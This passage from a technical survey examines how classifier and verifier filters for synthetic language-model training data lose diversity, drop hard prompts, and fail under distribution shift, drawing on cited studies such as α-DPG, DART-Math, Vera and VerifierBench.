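Filtering wastes the outputs it rejects, so developers often train the generator to produce accepted outputs directly. Models trained this way with reinforcement learning tend to give correct but repetitive answers. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the filtered distribution is a good target, but that the usual training objective loses diversity in approaching it.

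Reinforcement learning trains a generator, r, towards a target that approaches the filtered distribution, q, as the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this training minimises the "reverse" divergence, KL(r‖q), which is high when r gives probability to wrong answers but stays fairly low when r leaves out many of the right ones. The "forward" divergence, KL(q‖r), is high when even one right answer has almost no probability under r, but it can stay low when r gives some probability to wrong answers.

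Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences with a setting, α, that runs from the forward divergence at 0 to the reverse divergence at 1. One of their examples has one wrong answer and two right answers, which the filtered distribution gives equal probability. The table shows the divergence from the filtered distribution for three possible generators, where lower is better.

| Right answer 1 | Right answer 2 | Wrong answer | Divergence, α → 0 | Divergence, α = 0.99 |
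|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 34% | 0.42 | 34.1 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.57 | 10.3 |
| 1% | 89% | 10% | 1.67 | 10.6 |

The balanced generator scores best of the three at the forward end, even though a third of its answers are wrong. At α = 0.99 it scores by far the worst, and the other two score almost the same, although one of them almost never gives the first right answer. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into a penalty for wrong answers and a penalty for spreading probability unevenly over the right ones. As α approaches 1, the penalty for wrong answers grows without limit and outweighs the penalty for unevenness.

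They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Unlike a trained classifier, the checker is exact. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 10,000 problems and gave each version 256 attempts at 200 new ones. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method. The last column shows the Gini–Simpson index for the lemmas and theorems used in the proofs.

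| Training | Success rate per attempt | Problems solved within 256 attempts | Diversity of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55% | 86.5% | 0.88 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70% | 81.0% | 0.67 |
| GRPO, strong penalty | 61% | 87.0% | 0.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62% | 88.5% | 0.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67% | 86.0% | 0.83 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 72% | 81.5% | 0.66 |

GRPO without a penalty succeeded more often on single attempts than the original model, but the original model overtook it at 16 attempts and solved 11 more problems in total. On one problem, all 16 proofs that the researchers sampled from the GRPO model were identical. Setting α close to 1 gave nearly the same results as GRPO, which supports the explanation. With α = 0.25, the model kept most of its diversity and solved the most problems, though only four more than the original model.

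GRPO with a strong penalty also kept its diversity, at about the same success rate as α = 0.25, so some of the loss comes from leaving out the penalty. None of the trained models came close to the filtered distribution, which would never give a wrong proof. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the training process or a limit on what distributions the model can represent. They tested only one model on one task.

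Their defence of filtering also assumes a checker that accepts every correct answer. If a classifier accepts only 40% of good outputs in a rare style, the training target contains too little of that style. Even a generator that matched the target perfectly would use the style 4.5% of the time. This figure ignores any bad outputs that the classifier accepts.

### Keeping the range wide

A quota for each kind of output sets the mix directly. In the example with two styles, the filter accepts 855 common outputs and 40 rare ones. To restore the rare style to 10%, the developer can discard common outputs until 360 remain, which throws away 55% of the accepted set. Alternatively, the developer can keep all 855 and generate about 2.4 times as many outputs to get 95 rare ones. A lower threshold for the rare style avoids both the discarding and the extra generation, but it lets in more bad outputs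 of that style.

Generating takes less compute if the developer can ask for the missing kind of output. Lingo and Chhajer told their generator which categories had the fewest ideas and asked it to fill them. The system accepted 90.8% of the ideas from these prompts, compared with 98.0% from its most productive type of prompt, so targeting the gaps led to relatively few extra rejections. The full system, which varied its prompts in several ways and removed duplicates, produced 18 clusters of packaging ideas. A version that only removed duplicates produced 9 in a single run.

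However, quotas need stable categories. When Lingo and Chhajer let the generator name its own categories, it produced 707 for about 950 packaging ideas, or fewer than two ideas per category on average.

Removing duplicates can also leave too few examples to train a classifier well. For exam questions, the usual similarity limit of 0.85 left 54 training examples for a classifier with five categories. Relaxing the limit to 0.90 left 164, and the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 12.7% to 44.9%. For packaging ideas, the same change lowered the score from 30.5% to 14.2% because it spread the examples over 22 categories instead of 9.

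Another remedy is to filter for quality and then select for diversity. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* to write requests for AI systems that call software tools. In each round, a language model proposes several candidates and a prompted filter removes the unrealistic ones. The system ranks the rest by how much each would add to the diversity of the existing set, for example by counting new word sequences, and keeps the highest-ranked. It then revises the instructions to steer the next round towards valid and different candidates.

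The resulting 1,793 examples were about as realistic as those in two published datasets and more diverse on most measures. A model trained on them was about seven percentage points more accurate on a standard test than models trained on equal amounts of the published data. The datasets differed in other ways, so diversity may not explain the whole gain.

The method needs several rounds of generation per example, and each comparison takes longer as the set grows. It can also lower quality. When Greenstein and colleagues diversified the details of every tool call in a multi-step request, too many combinations became implausible, so they diversified only one call per request.

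Sometimes a developer can repair an output instead of rejecting it. Many of the texts in Chung and colleagues' study were usable but had the wrong label. Correcting every label raised the accuracy of the trained models by 14.4 percentage points on the most varied data, and diversity didn't change because no text was removed. The experiment used another model in place of human labellers. With human labellers, paying for their time would be the main cost.

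The most direct remedy is to train the classifier on examples like those it wrongly rejects. Kim and colleagues retrained a small classifier on standard English alone, and the rate at which it wrongly rejected harmless prompts differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points between standard English and the dialects. When 1% of the training set was in dialect, roughly 40 examples, the gap fell to about 0.1 points and overall accuracy did not drop. With half as many dialect examples, the average gap was 5.2 points. Repeating the scarce examples so that the classifier saw equal numbers from each dialect reduced this to 3.0 points, but results varied widely between training runs.

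The classifier would probably need more examples for real dialect text. The training and test prompts came from the same translation process, and the task was easy enough that most versions of the classifier were more than 99% accurate.

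## Does filtering favour easy cases?

Filtering usually leaves fewer outputs for hard prompts than for easy ones, and a larger share of the hard prompts' remaining outputs is bad. This happens even when the classifier is equally accurate on both. Many classifiers are also less accurate on hard prompts, which makes the imbalance worse.

### One filter, two prompts

Suppose a filter has T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 for every prompt, and a developer draws 1,000 outputs for each of two prompts. Good outputs make up 80% of the total for the easy prompt and 5% for the hard one.

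| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs before filtering | 800 | 50 |
| Good outputs accepted | 720 | 45 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 20 | 95 |
| Acceptance rate | 74% | 14% |
| Precision | 97% | 32% |

The hard prompt accounts for half of the draws but only 16% of the accepted outputs. It also accounts for 95 of the 115 accepted outputs that are wrong. Two thirds of the accepted outputs for the hard prompt are wrong, which a reader could not tell from the overall precision of 87%.

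A better classifier would accept fewer bad outputs for the hard prompt, but it would not restore the balance between the two prompts. A perfect filter would accept 800 outputs for the easy prompt and 50 for the hard one, so the hard prompt's share of accepted outputs would fall further, to 6%.

With fewer draws, some hard prompts drop out of the filtered set because none of their outputs is good. If π is the base rate of good outputs for a prompt, the chance that ten draws contain no good output is (1 − π)^10. This is about 60% when π is 5%, and about one in ten million when π is 80%.

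### Accuracy on hard prompts

If T falls to 0.6 and F rises to 0.2 on the hard prompt, the filter accepts 30 good outputs and 190 bad ones, and precision drops from 32% to 14%.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how T and F change with difficulty for prompted judges. They used 15 language models as both generators and judges, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They defined a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct answers across the models. T rose steadily as problems became easier, while F showed no clear trend.

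The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that solved a hard problem incorrectly would reject a correct solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. A trained classifier that outputs only a score may fail for other reasons.

Reward models are closer to trained classifiers. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested nine of them on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to GPQA science questions that Llama gets right less than 20% of the time. The reward models' AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.52, about what random scores would give. On similarly hard MATH-500 problems, the best reward model had an AUC of 0.76 and the next best 0.60.

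These figures cover only hard problems, so they don't show how much accuracy the reward models lost. A pooled AUC would probably fall somewhat anyway, because hard problems vary less in difficulty.

Bae also set thresholds that accept about 5% of wrong answers, this time on problems that the generator solves less than 30% of the time. The precision figures below are approximate and were calculated from the other columns.

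| Reward model | Problems | Base rate | T | F | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen process reward model | MATH-500 | 13% | 54% | 5% | 62% |
| InternLM2 | MATH-500 | 13% | 7% | 5% | 17% |
| ArmoRM | GPQA | 12% | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| Qwen process reward model | GPQA | 12% | 3% | 5% | 8% |

The Qwen model was a useful filter for hard mathematics, but it was worse than no filter on the science questions because it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

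According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), general-purpose language models used as verifiers lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose 8. The size of the loss therefore depends a good deal on the verifier.

### Training data filtered by final answer

A filter that makes almost no mistakes can still lose most of the hard cases. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a training set in which GPT-3.5 wrote several solutions to each problem in the MATH training set. The filter kept a solution if its final answer matched the known one.

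The filter accepted no solutions for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest of MATH's five levels. That level had more problems than any other but supplied only 10.5% of the accepted solutions. This was because the generator made the same number of attempts at every problem and few or none succeeded on the hard ones, not because the filter misclassified their solutions.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, found that it can be better not to filter by final answer. To teach a reasoning model to reason more briefly on easy problems, they trained it on its own reasoning traces for 1,000 problems, shortening a trace where a simpler model needed only part of it to find the answer. For comparison, they trained another copy on only the 421 traces with correct answers. They tested both on two mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

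| Training data | AIME25 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| 1,000 unfiltered traces | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 421 correct traces | 43.3% | 33.3% |

The filtered set had only 421 traces and the other had 1,000, so the result could reflect a shortage of data. Training on a random 421 of the 1,000 traces would have tested this, but the comparison did not include it. In a separate experiment with a different model and an earlier AIME competition, Fan and colleagues varied the number of traces from 200 to 1,000. Scores stayed between 46.7% and 52.5% and did not rise steadily, which is weak evidence against sample size as the explanation.

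Fan and colleagues argue that the filter removed the most useful traces. It disproportionately rejected long, exploratory traces on difficult problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. The model trained on correct traces also produced shorter reasoning on HMMT25, using 9,300 tokens per problem compared with 15,600 for the other model. The two models produced similar amounts on AIME25.

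They also suggest that a model can learn to break a problem down and check its steps even from a trace with a wrong answer. Separating this explanation from the loss of hard problems through filtering would require comparing correct and incorrect traces for the same hard problems.

The loss of difficult examples seems a more likely explanation than sample size, but the evidence for any explanation is thin. The gap is two problems on AIME25 and six on HMMT25, and chance could produce gaps that size. Both trained models also did much worse on AIME25 than the original model.

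### Pairs that differ only slightly

In *PADMÉ*, the difficulty is in comparing two outputs. *PADMÉ* instructed a language model to handle the same customer-service task at two of three quality levels (bad, acceptable or good). Two prompted judges then compared the transcripts, and the filter discarded the pair if either judge disagreed with the intended order. The model got up to two more attempts at each discarded pair.

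| Intended levels | Share of generated pairs accepted | Planned pairs filled after retries |
|---|---|---|
| Bad and good | 72.4% | 96% |
| Acceptable and good | 56.5% | 88% |
| Bad and acceptable | 52.5% | 84% |

Pairs with a narrow quality gap passed the filter less often. Retries corrected most of the imbalance, and the three types made up 36%, 33% and 31% of the final dataset.

Some of these rejections were probably correct. When the instructions specify only a small difference, the transcript meant to be better is more likely to be no better than the other, and a perfect filter would also reject that pair.

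The filter also doesn't seem to have removed pairs that people found hard to judge. Annotators rated their confidence from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.49 before filtering and 1.51 afterwards. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference between accepted and rejected pairs.

### Valid questions that look broken

When a language model writes both the questions and the answers, the filter also has to catch ambiguous or impossible questions. A common test is whether a model can answer them, but a model may fail either because the question is flawed or because it is sound but too hard for that model.

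*MindLoom* (2026) describes a pipeline that samples three solutions to each generated question. If a prompted judge marks all three wrong, the pipeline excludes the question from training because it has no verified solution to train on. *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025) treats a small model's uncertainty about its own multiple-choice question as a sign that the question may be ambiguous.

In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) studied how validity relates to difficulty. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrote mathematics problems with solutions, and a 9-billion-parameter student model tried each problem 16 times. They kept a problem if the student reached the intended answer in between 10% and 90% of attempts (2 to 14 out of 16). For most of the generated problems, the student never reached the intended answer.

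The next table shows how often a valid question would survive each rule, assuming independent attempts and correct marking.

| Student's true success rate | At least 1 of 3 correct | 2 to 14 of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 4% |
| 5% | 14% | 19% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 80% | 99% | 86% |

Both rules would discard more than 80% of valid questions that the student can solve only one time in twenty.

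How serious this loss is depends on how many of the hard problems are valid. Havrilla and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solve the problems, and counted a problem as valid if its answer matched the intended one. Problems that the student solved less often were less likely to count as valid. Gemini's own mistakes may explain some of this trend, because it would also miss the intended answer more often on hard problems that were sound.

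The experiment measures how many hard problems are flawed, but not how many sound ones the filter rejects. Measuring that would require experts to check a sample of the rejected problems.

Among the problems that passed, harder ones made better training data despite their flaws. With about 33,000 problems in each training set, a model trained on problems with an average success rate of 20% scored more than 2.5 percentage points higher on MATH than one trained on problems with an average of 80%. However, when Havrilla and colleagues generated new problems from the hardest accepted ones, models trained on the new problems did worse than those trained on problems generated from the original seed set. The researchers suspect that flawed problems produced more flawed problems.

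A validity check doesn't always favour easy questions. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, a model prompted to review questions on German law accepted all 441 at the highest of four difficulty levels, which required combining several sections of a statute. Most rejections were at the two easiest levels, where many questions repeated one another. The model was given the relevant law and checked whether the text supported the answer, so it didn't have to work out the answer unaided. The 100% acceptance rate could also mean that the model couldn't spot mistakes in the hardest questions.

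### More attempts for hard prompts

The most direct remedy is to keep sampling until the hard prompts have enough accepted outputs. Tong and colleagues tried two versions of this with a 7-billion-parameter generator. One collected 40 correct solutions for every problem, while the other collected more for harder problems, up to 192. They compared both with ordinary filtering, using about 590,000 examples each time. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

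| Model trained | Ordinary filtering | Equal number per problem | More for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker models gained 3 to 4.5 points, and the two stronger ones gained about 1. Favouring hard problems slightly lowered all four models' scores on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark.

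Adding one correct solution for each missing hard problem helped little, which suggests that models need many examples to learn from hard problems. The team drew about 150 million solutions, using 160 days of computing on one A100 processor, to reach the target number of examples for more than 95% of problems. They estimate that about a tenth as many solutions would have been enough to reach it for 90%.

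A method that uses fewer attempts is to retry only the problems that have no correct solution yet. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 2 attempts at every problem, then 10 more at the unsolved ones, then 100 more at those still unsolved. A problem with a 5% success rate per attempt has a 10% chance of a correct solution after the first round, 46% after the second and 99.7% after the third. Most easy problems need only the first two attempts.

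Extra attempts can also be wasted. For a problem with base rate π, the chance that the first k attempts fail and the next one succeeds is π(1 − π)^k. For k = 15, this chance peaks at 2.4%, at a base rate of one in sixteen. It is close to zero for easy problems, which the model has almost certainly solved already, and 0.1% for a problem with a base rate of one in a thousand.

Bae tested several published rules that give harder problems more attempts, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. The aim was to solve as many problems as possible at least once. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the best rule achieved 74% of the possible improvement over equal allocation. For Pythia-1.4B, a much weaker model, it achieved none, because it gave too many attempts to problems the model almost never solves.

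This doesn't contradict the results of Tong and colleagues. Their generator could solve nearly all the problems given enough attempts, and they wanted many solutions to each hard problem, whereas Bae counted a problem as finished after one solution.

### Quotas with an imperfect filter

Tong and colleagues could check answers against a key. When a classifier does the filtering instead, collecting more outputs for hard prompts also collects more bad ones. In the two-prompt example, getting 100 accepted outputs for each prompt takes about 135 draws for the easy prompt and 714 for the hard one. Only 32 of the hard prompt's 100 accepted outputs are good, so balancing the set lowers overall precision from 87% to 65%.

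A stricter threshold for hard prompts would help if the classifier were accurate enough to support it. At a base rate of 5%, a precision of 90% requires a T/F of 171. Most of the trained filters compared earlier had a T/F between 3 and 7, which would give a precision of 14 to 27% at this base rate.

When a prompt has no good outputs, extra attempts only give the filter more chances to accept a bad one. Bae found that on problem sets where the model's average success rate was between 1% and 9%, a checker with an F of 5% removed nearly all the benefit of directing attempts towards solvable problems.

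Using a stronger generator for the hard prompts raises the base rate, but its mistakes can be harder to catch. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, one judge accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Suppose the stronger generator raises the base rate from 5% to 30%, and the filter accepts wrong answers at the same rates as that judge and 90% of correct answers in both cases. Precision then rises from 13% to 32%, only two points above the new base rate.

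### Keeping a band of success rates

Developers can also select prompts by success rate, as Havrilla and colleagues did, and drop both the easiest and the hardest. Bae notes that some reinforcement learning methods drop prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, because the model can't learn from them. This filtering saves computation and removes many broken questions, but it also removes the hardest valid ones. A prompt's success rate depends on the model, so developers can keep the rejected prompts and test them again once the model has improved.

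Text alone is an unreliable guide to how difficult a weak model will find a problem. Bae asked Gemini and Claude to judge the difficulty of 128 MATH problems. Their judgements had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with Llama-3-70B's success rates, but only 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' success rates. On the hardest sets, past results from a related model predicted difficulty better, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.93.

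The filter's acceptance rate for each prompt also gives a rough indication and can show where human checking would help most. In the two-prompt example, reviewers who checked only the hard prompt's 140 accepted outputs could remove 95 of the 115 bad outputs accepted across both prompts. This would raise overall precision from 87% to 97%, but leave only 45 outputs for the hard prompt.

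## Why does a filter that tested well fail on newly generated text?

A filter's T and F describe the texts in its test set. Both rates can change when new text comes from another source or another generator, or when a cue that the classifier relied on stops tracking quality. A test can also miss mistakes if the people who built it made the same assumptions as the people who built the filter. And some defects exist only in a collection of outputs, so no filter that scores one output at a time can find them. (Searching hard for high-scoring outputs brings out further errors, which the next section covers.)

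### Text from a new source

The commonsense filter that West and colleagues trained on GPT-3's statements clearly illustrates distribution shift. On GPT-3's own output, its strictest threshold raised precision from 78.5% to 96.4%. In *VERA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the same filter on questions from 29 datasets. Most were multiple-choice, and the rest asked whether a statement was true. They turned each possible answer into a statement and took the highest-scoring statement as the classifier's choice.

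They also tested a specialist filter for I2D2, another system that generates commonsense statements, and their own model, Vera. Bhagavatula and colleagues had trained the I2D2 filter in 2022 on 12,000 labelled statements from that system. Vera has five billion parameters and was trained on about seven million statements on many subjects. The guessing rates below are calculated from the number of answers per question.

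| Questions | Guessing | West and colleagues' filter | I2D2 filter | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 datasets in Vera's training data | 34% | 36.6% | 55.0% | 85.5% |
| 5 new datasets, similar tasks | 37% | 38.3% | 54.8% | 81.7% |
| 7 new datasets, less similar tasks | 39% | 43.4% | 67.1% | 83.4% |

West and colleagues' filter did little better than guessing on these questions. This was a severe test, because the filter was trained only on statements about everyday events, while many of the questions concern science or arithmetic. A different threshold would not have helped on the questions with several answers, because the choice there depends only on which statement scores highest, and the classifier could no longer rank good statements above bad ones.

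Vera also beat the I2D2 filter by two points of AUC-ROC on I2D2's own statements. That result is weak evidence of generalisation, because Vera's training data included about 26,000 labelled I2D2 statements, more than the I2D2 filter was trained on. The results on the new datasets are better evidence that broad training helps.

Liu and colleagues tested Vera on text from a newer generator, ChatGPT. They collected 27 commonsense mistakes that people had reported ChatGPT making and wrote a corrected version of each. Their published percentages imply that Vera rejected 20 of the mistakes and 2 of the corrections, for an F of 26% and a T of 93%. People tend to report striking mistakes, and the researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so the rates on ChatGPT's ordinary output could be quite different.

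Vera was also less well calibrated on generated statements. Its scores differed from the share of statements that were correct by an average of at most 3 percentage points on the question datasets, but by as much as 8 points on collections of generated statements.

A low rejection rate on synthetic text can be hard to interpret. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a large synthetic training corpus for Indian languages, in which quality classifiers flagged 3.40% of the outputs. The text may have been good, or the classifiers may have missed its faults. A classifier trained to detect the faults of web pages, such as menus and spam, will find few of them in a language model's output and may miss faults that web pages rarely have. Labelling a sample of the accepted documents would show which explanation is right.

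Human writing is hard to represent in a training set because it varies so much. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that the embeddings of machine-written texts lie close together, while those of human texts are more spread out. A classifier trained on only a few kinds of human writing tends to learn a boundary that fits those examples and fails on others. This is a risk for a filter meant to select text that reads as if a person wrote it.

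### How errors change with the generator

A new generator can change a filter's errors even if the prompts stay the same. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that pass the tests, those from weaker models are more often wrong. Iyengar reanalysed the programs they had released and found that wrong programs from stronger models pass more often. On HumanEval's original tests, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Across 17 models, the pass rate for wrong programs had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the share of first attempts that were correct.

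The two papers use the term "false positive rate" for different quantities, although Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result. Iyengar measures F, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Stroebl and colleagues plot the precision of the accepted programs, so their errors are the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on the base rate.

The table shows how the two can move in opposite directions. It uses invented generators and a filter that accepts every good output.

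| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs, of 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Bad outputs, of 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| F | 2% | 30% |
| Bad outputs accepted | 18 | 30 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are bad | 15% | 3% |

The strong generator's mistakes are 15 times as likely to pass the filter, but it makes far fewer of them and produces many more good outputs.

In Iyengar's figures, the tests catch a larger share of the weaker models' mistakes, but those models make so many that the few that pass still form a large part of what the filter accepts. This suggests a simpler explanation than Stroebl and colleagues' proposal that weaker models write fragile code that exploits the limits of the tests.

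A developer who switches to a stronger generator may therefore see precision rise and not notice that F has risen too. The higher F becomes a problem when the generator is given harder tasks and fewer of its outputs are good. If only 100 of the stronger generator's 1,000 outputs were good and F stayed at 30%, the filter would accept 270 bad outputs, and 73% of the outputs it accepted would be bad.

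One likely reason for the higher F is that many of a weak model's wrong programs fail on almost any input, while a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues read ten wrong programs that had passed the original tests. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty input or ran too slowly on large ones.

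For checkers that give a score, Iyengar traced the effect to the threshold. In the test, 19 reward models scored answers that two versions of Llama 3.1 gave to MATH-500 problems. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter version more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter one. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger version's wrong answers more often, about as many as expected by chance.

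The larger model's answers therefore tended to get higher scores whether they were right or wrong. If every score rises by 0.1, a fixed threshold accepts more good outputs and more bad ones, and raising the threshold by 0.1 restores both rates. This adjustment requires labelled outputs from the new generator, and it works only if the classifier can still rank good outputs above bad ones. It would not have fixed West and colleagues' filter. Unit tests and judges that output only yes or no have no threshold to adjust. The reward-model result comes from two related generators and one set of problems, so other scored filters may not recover as fully.

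### Surface features

A classifier learns whatever best predicts its training labels, which may be a feature that is easier to detect than the quality the labels are meant to record. Suppose most of the correct answers in a training set are long and most of the incorrect ones are short. A classifier can then score well by measuring length, even on a test set from the same source. If a new generator writes long answers whether or not they are correct, the filter will accept nearly all of them. A confident tone or a tidy layout could mislead a classifier in the same way.

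A quality filter trained with human texts as the good examples and machine-written texts as the bad ones could easily pass its test by recognising who wrote each text, without learning anything about quality. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) tested a classifier that used only how often each word appeared in a text, and it identified human writing with an F1 score of 0.99. In use, every text the filter scored would be machine-written, so recognising human writing would not help it separate good texts from bad ones.

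Some surface features track quality, at least for a while. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules for naming variables, limiting line length and adding comments. For every model and all four measures of style, wrong programs that passed the original tests broke these rules more often than correct programs. A classifier trained on those programs could learn to reward tidy code, which would lead it to reject some programs with real bugs. But it would accept tidy code with the same bugs from a later model.

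Format can also affect what a filter selects. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a test of four classifiers that developers use to select web text for training language models. The researchers inserted 35 documents of benchmark questions into a large web corpus, then ranked the corpus with each classifier. One classifier, used for the OLMo 2 model, had learned to distinguish machine-written instructions and popular explanatory forum posts from ordinary web text. The researchers wanted to explain why OLMo 2's training data contained more benchmark material than its predecessor's, and they concluded that a classifier's training examples can strongly influence how much of this material it selects. Benchmark questions resemble written instructions, so a classifier that favours one may well favour the other. A developer who wanted clear, informative text would then also get test questions, which make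 the model's later benchmark scores unreliable.

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce Vera's reliance on surface features. They trained it on groups of similar statements, most with one correct member, to pick out the correct one. They also added wrong answers written by a language model, in case people write wrong answers in recognisable ways. This slightly lowered accuracy on the datasets Vera was trained on but raised it on new ones, as one would expect if Vera had been relying on patterns in how people write questions and answers.

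Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Vera is still not very robust to paraphrase and negation. It scored the false statement "It is possible to draw a diagonal line in a triangle" 0.80, and the same sentence with "impossible" 0.28. It made the same mistake with a claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse by one day. Both false statements contain "possible" and both corrections contain "impossible", though two examples can't show whether the word itself caused the errors. The filters that rejected harmless prompts because of their dialect are a more thoroughly tested case of wording affecting the result more than meaning.

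### Mistakes that checkers share

Using several checkers helps most when they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight prompted judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, all written by Llama-3.1-70B. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges. The judges accepted about half of the answers on average, so if their mistakes had been independent, at least six would have accepted the same answer only about 15% of the time.

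A majority vote can therefore make matters worse. Suppose a filter accepts an output when most of k judges accept it, and write T_k and F_k for the resulting rates. Since a filter multiplies the odds of a good output by T/F, voting lowers the precision of accepted outputs exactly when

F_k ÷ F_1 > T_k ÷ T_1.

Voting does harm when it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones, whatever the base rate. A rise in false acceptances is not enough, because true acceptances may rise by a larger factor.

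Voting exaggerates whatever most judges already think of an output. If each judge has a 75% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a large panel will almost certainly accept it. If each has a 5% chance, the panel will almost certainly reject it. Iyengar gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers are of the first kind, 40% are of the second, and 40% of all answers are correct. The effect of a very large panel depends on how the judges treat the correct answers:

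| Correct answers | F, one judge → panel | T, one judge → panel | Precision, one judge → panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge accepts 90% of them and rejects the other 10% | 47% → 60% | 90% → 90% | 56% → 50% |
| Each judge has a 60% chance of accepting any of them | 47% → 60% | 60% → 100% | 46% → 53% |

In the first row, the judges already agree about every correct answer, so voting doesn't help. In the second row, voting corrects their occasional mistakes.

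With real judges, the effect of voting depended on the questions. On MATH-500, going from one vote to a majority of nine raised F by a factor of 1.05, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and T by a factor of 1.03, from 93.1% to 95.5%. Voting lowered the highest achievable precision on 61% of the problems, but gains on the others kept the average at about 72%. The share of problems answered correctly changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points, so the extra votes were mostly wasted computation. On the GPQA science questions, nine votes cut F by a quarter and raised T by 7%. The highest achievable precision rose on 86% of the questions, and its average rose from 57% to 64%.

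A trained classifier gives a text the same score each time, so running it nine times would change nothing. A developer could train several classifiers, but if they all learn from the same labels, they will share the labellers' consistent mistakes. Combining different kinds of checker can help, but doesn't always. Iyengar also tested Weaver, which combines many weak checkers into one score, by submitting the answer it scored highest. That answer was correct on 86 to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it was correct on about 43%, less than the 46 to 49% from a single judge's vote.

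### Filters that reject every answer

A filter and its test can also miss the same errors. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) asked language model agents to write programs that check whether a solution to a task is valid. These programs are not trained classifiers, but they show what can happen when a filter's author also chooses its test cases. The benchmark has 222 tasks, including customer-service work, calls to software tools and bug fixes. It tests each program on hidden solutions, including several valid ones that differ from the expected answer.

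All 19 models wrote programs that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Averaged over tasks, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6-astra, which had the best overall score, accepted 67.4%.

Most of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they were given. In detailed records for nine models, such programs caused 88 to 96% of the wrongful rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, about a third of the programs rejected everything.

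This concentration limits how much resampling helps. If a filter had an independent 67.4% chance of accepting each valid solution, it would accept at least one of five valid solutions more than 99% of the time. If it instead rejects every solution to a third of the tasks, generating more solutions will never get one accepted for those tasks. The average T is about the same in both cases.

Such a filter can also look impressively strict, because a filter that rejects everything catches every bad output. On tasks that involve changing the state of a system, GPT-5.6-sol's programs accepted none of the deliberately deceptive solutions but only 23% of the valid ones.

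Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to rules that were not in the task. For a bank's customer-service task, one agent listed the tools solutions could use but left out a permitted query that only reads a customer's dispute history. Its program rejected all nine valid solutions. Another agent left headphones out of its keyword list for recognising office items, so its program counted two items instead of three and also rejected all nine valid solutions.

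The agents had tested their programs before submitting them. The researchers examined 16 faulty programs in detail. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that the program's mistaken rule allowed. In the other eight, the agent had never seen its program accept a complete valid solution. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split does not show how common each problem is. Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort changed its overall score by about one point or less.

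If a trained classifier's training examples all solve a problem by one method, it may reject every solution that uses another. Test examples from the same collection won't reveal this.

### Defects in a set of good outputs

Even a perfect filter can accept a bad dataset, because it judges each text separately. If it accepts one customer complaint as realistic and well written, it will also accept a thousand copies of it. It will also accept 10,000 sound multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always B, and a model trained on them could learn to choose B without reading the question.

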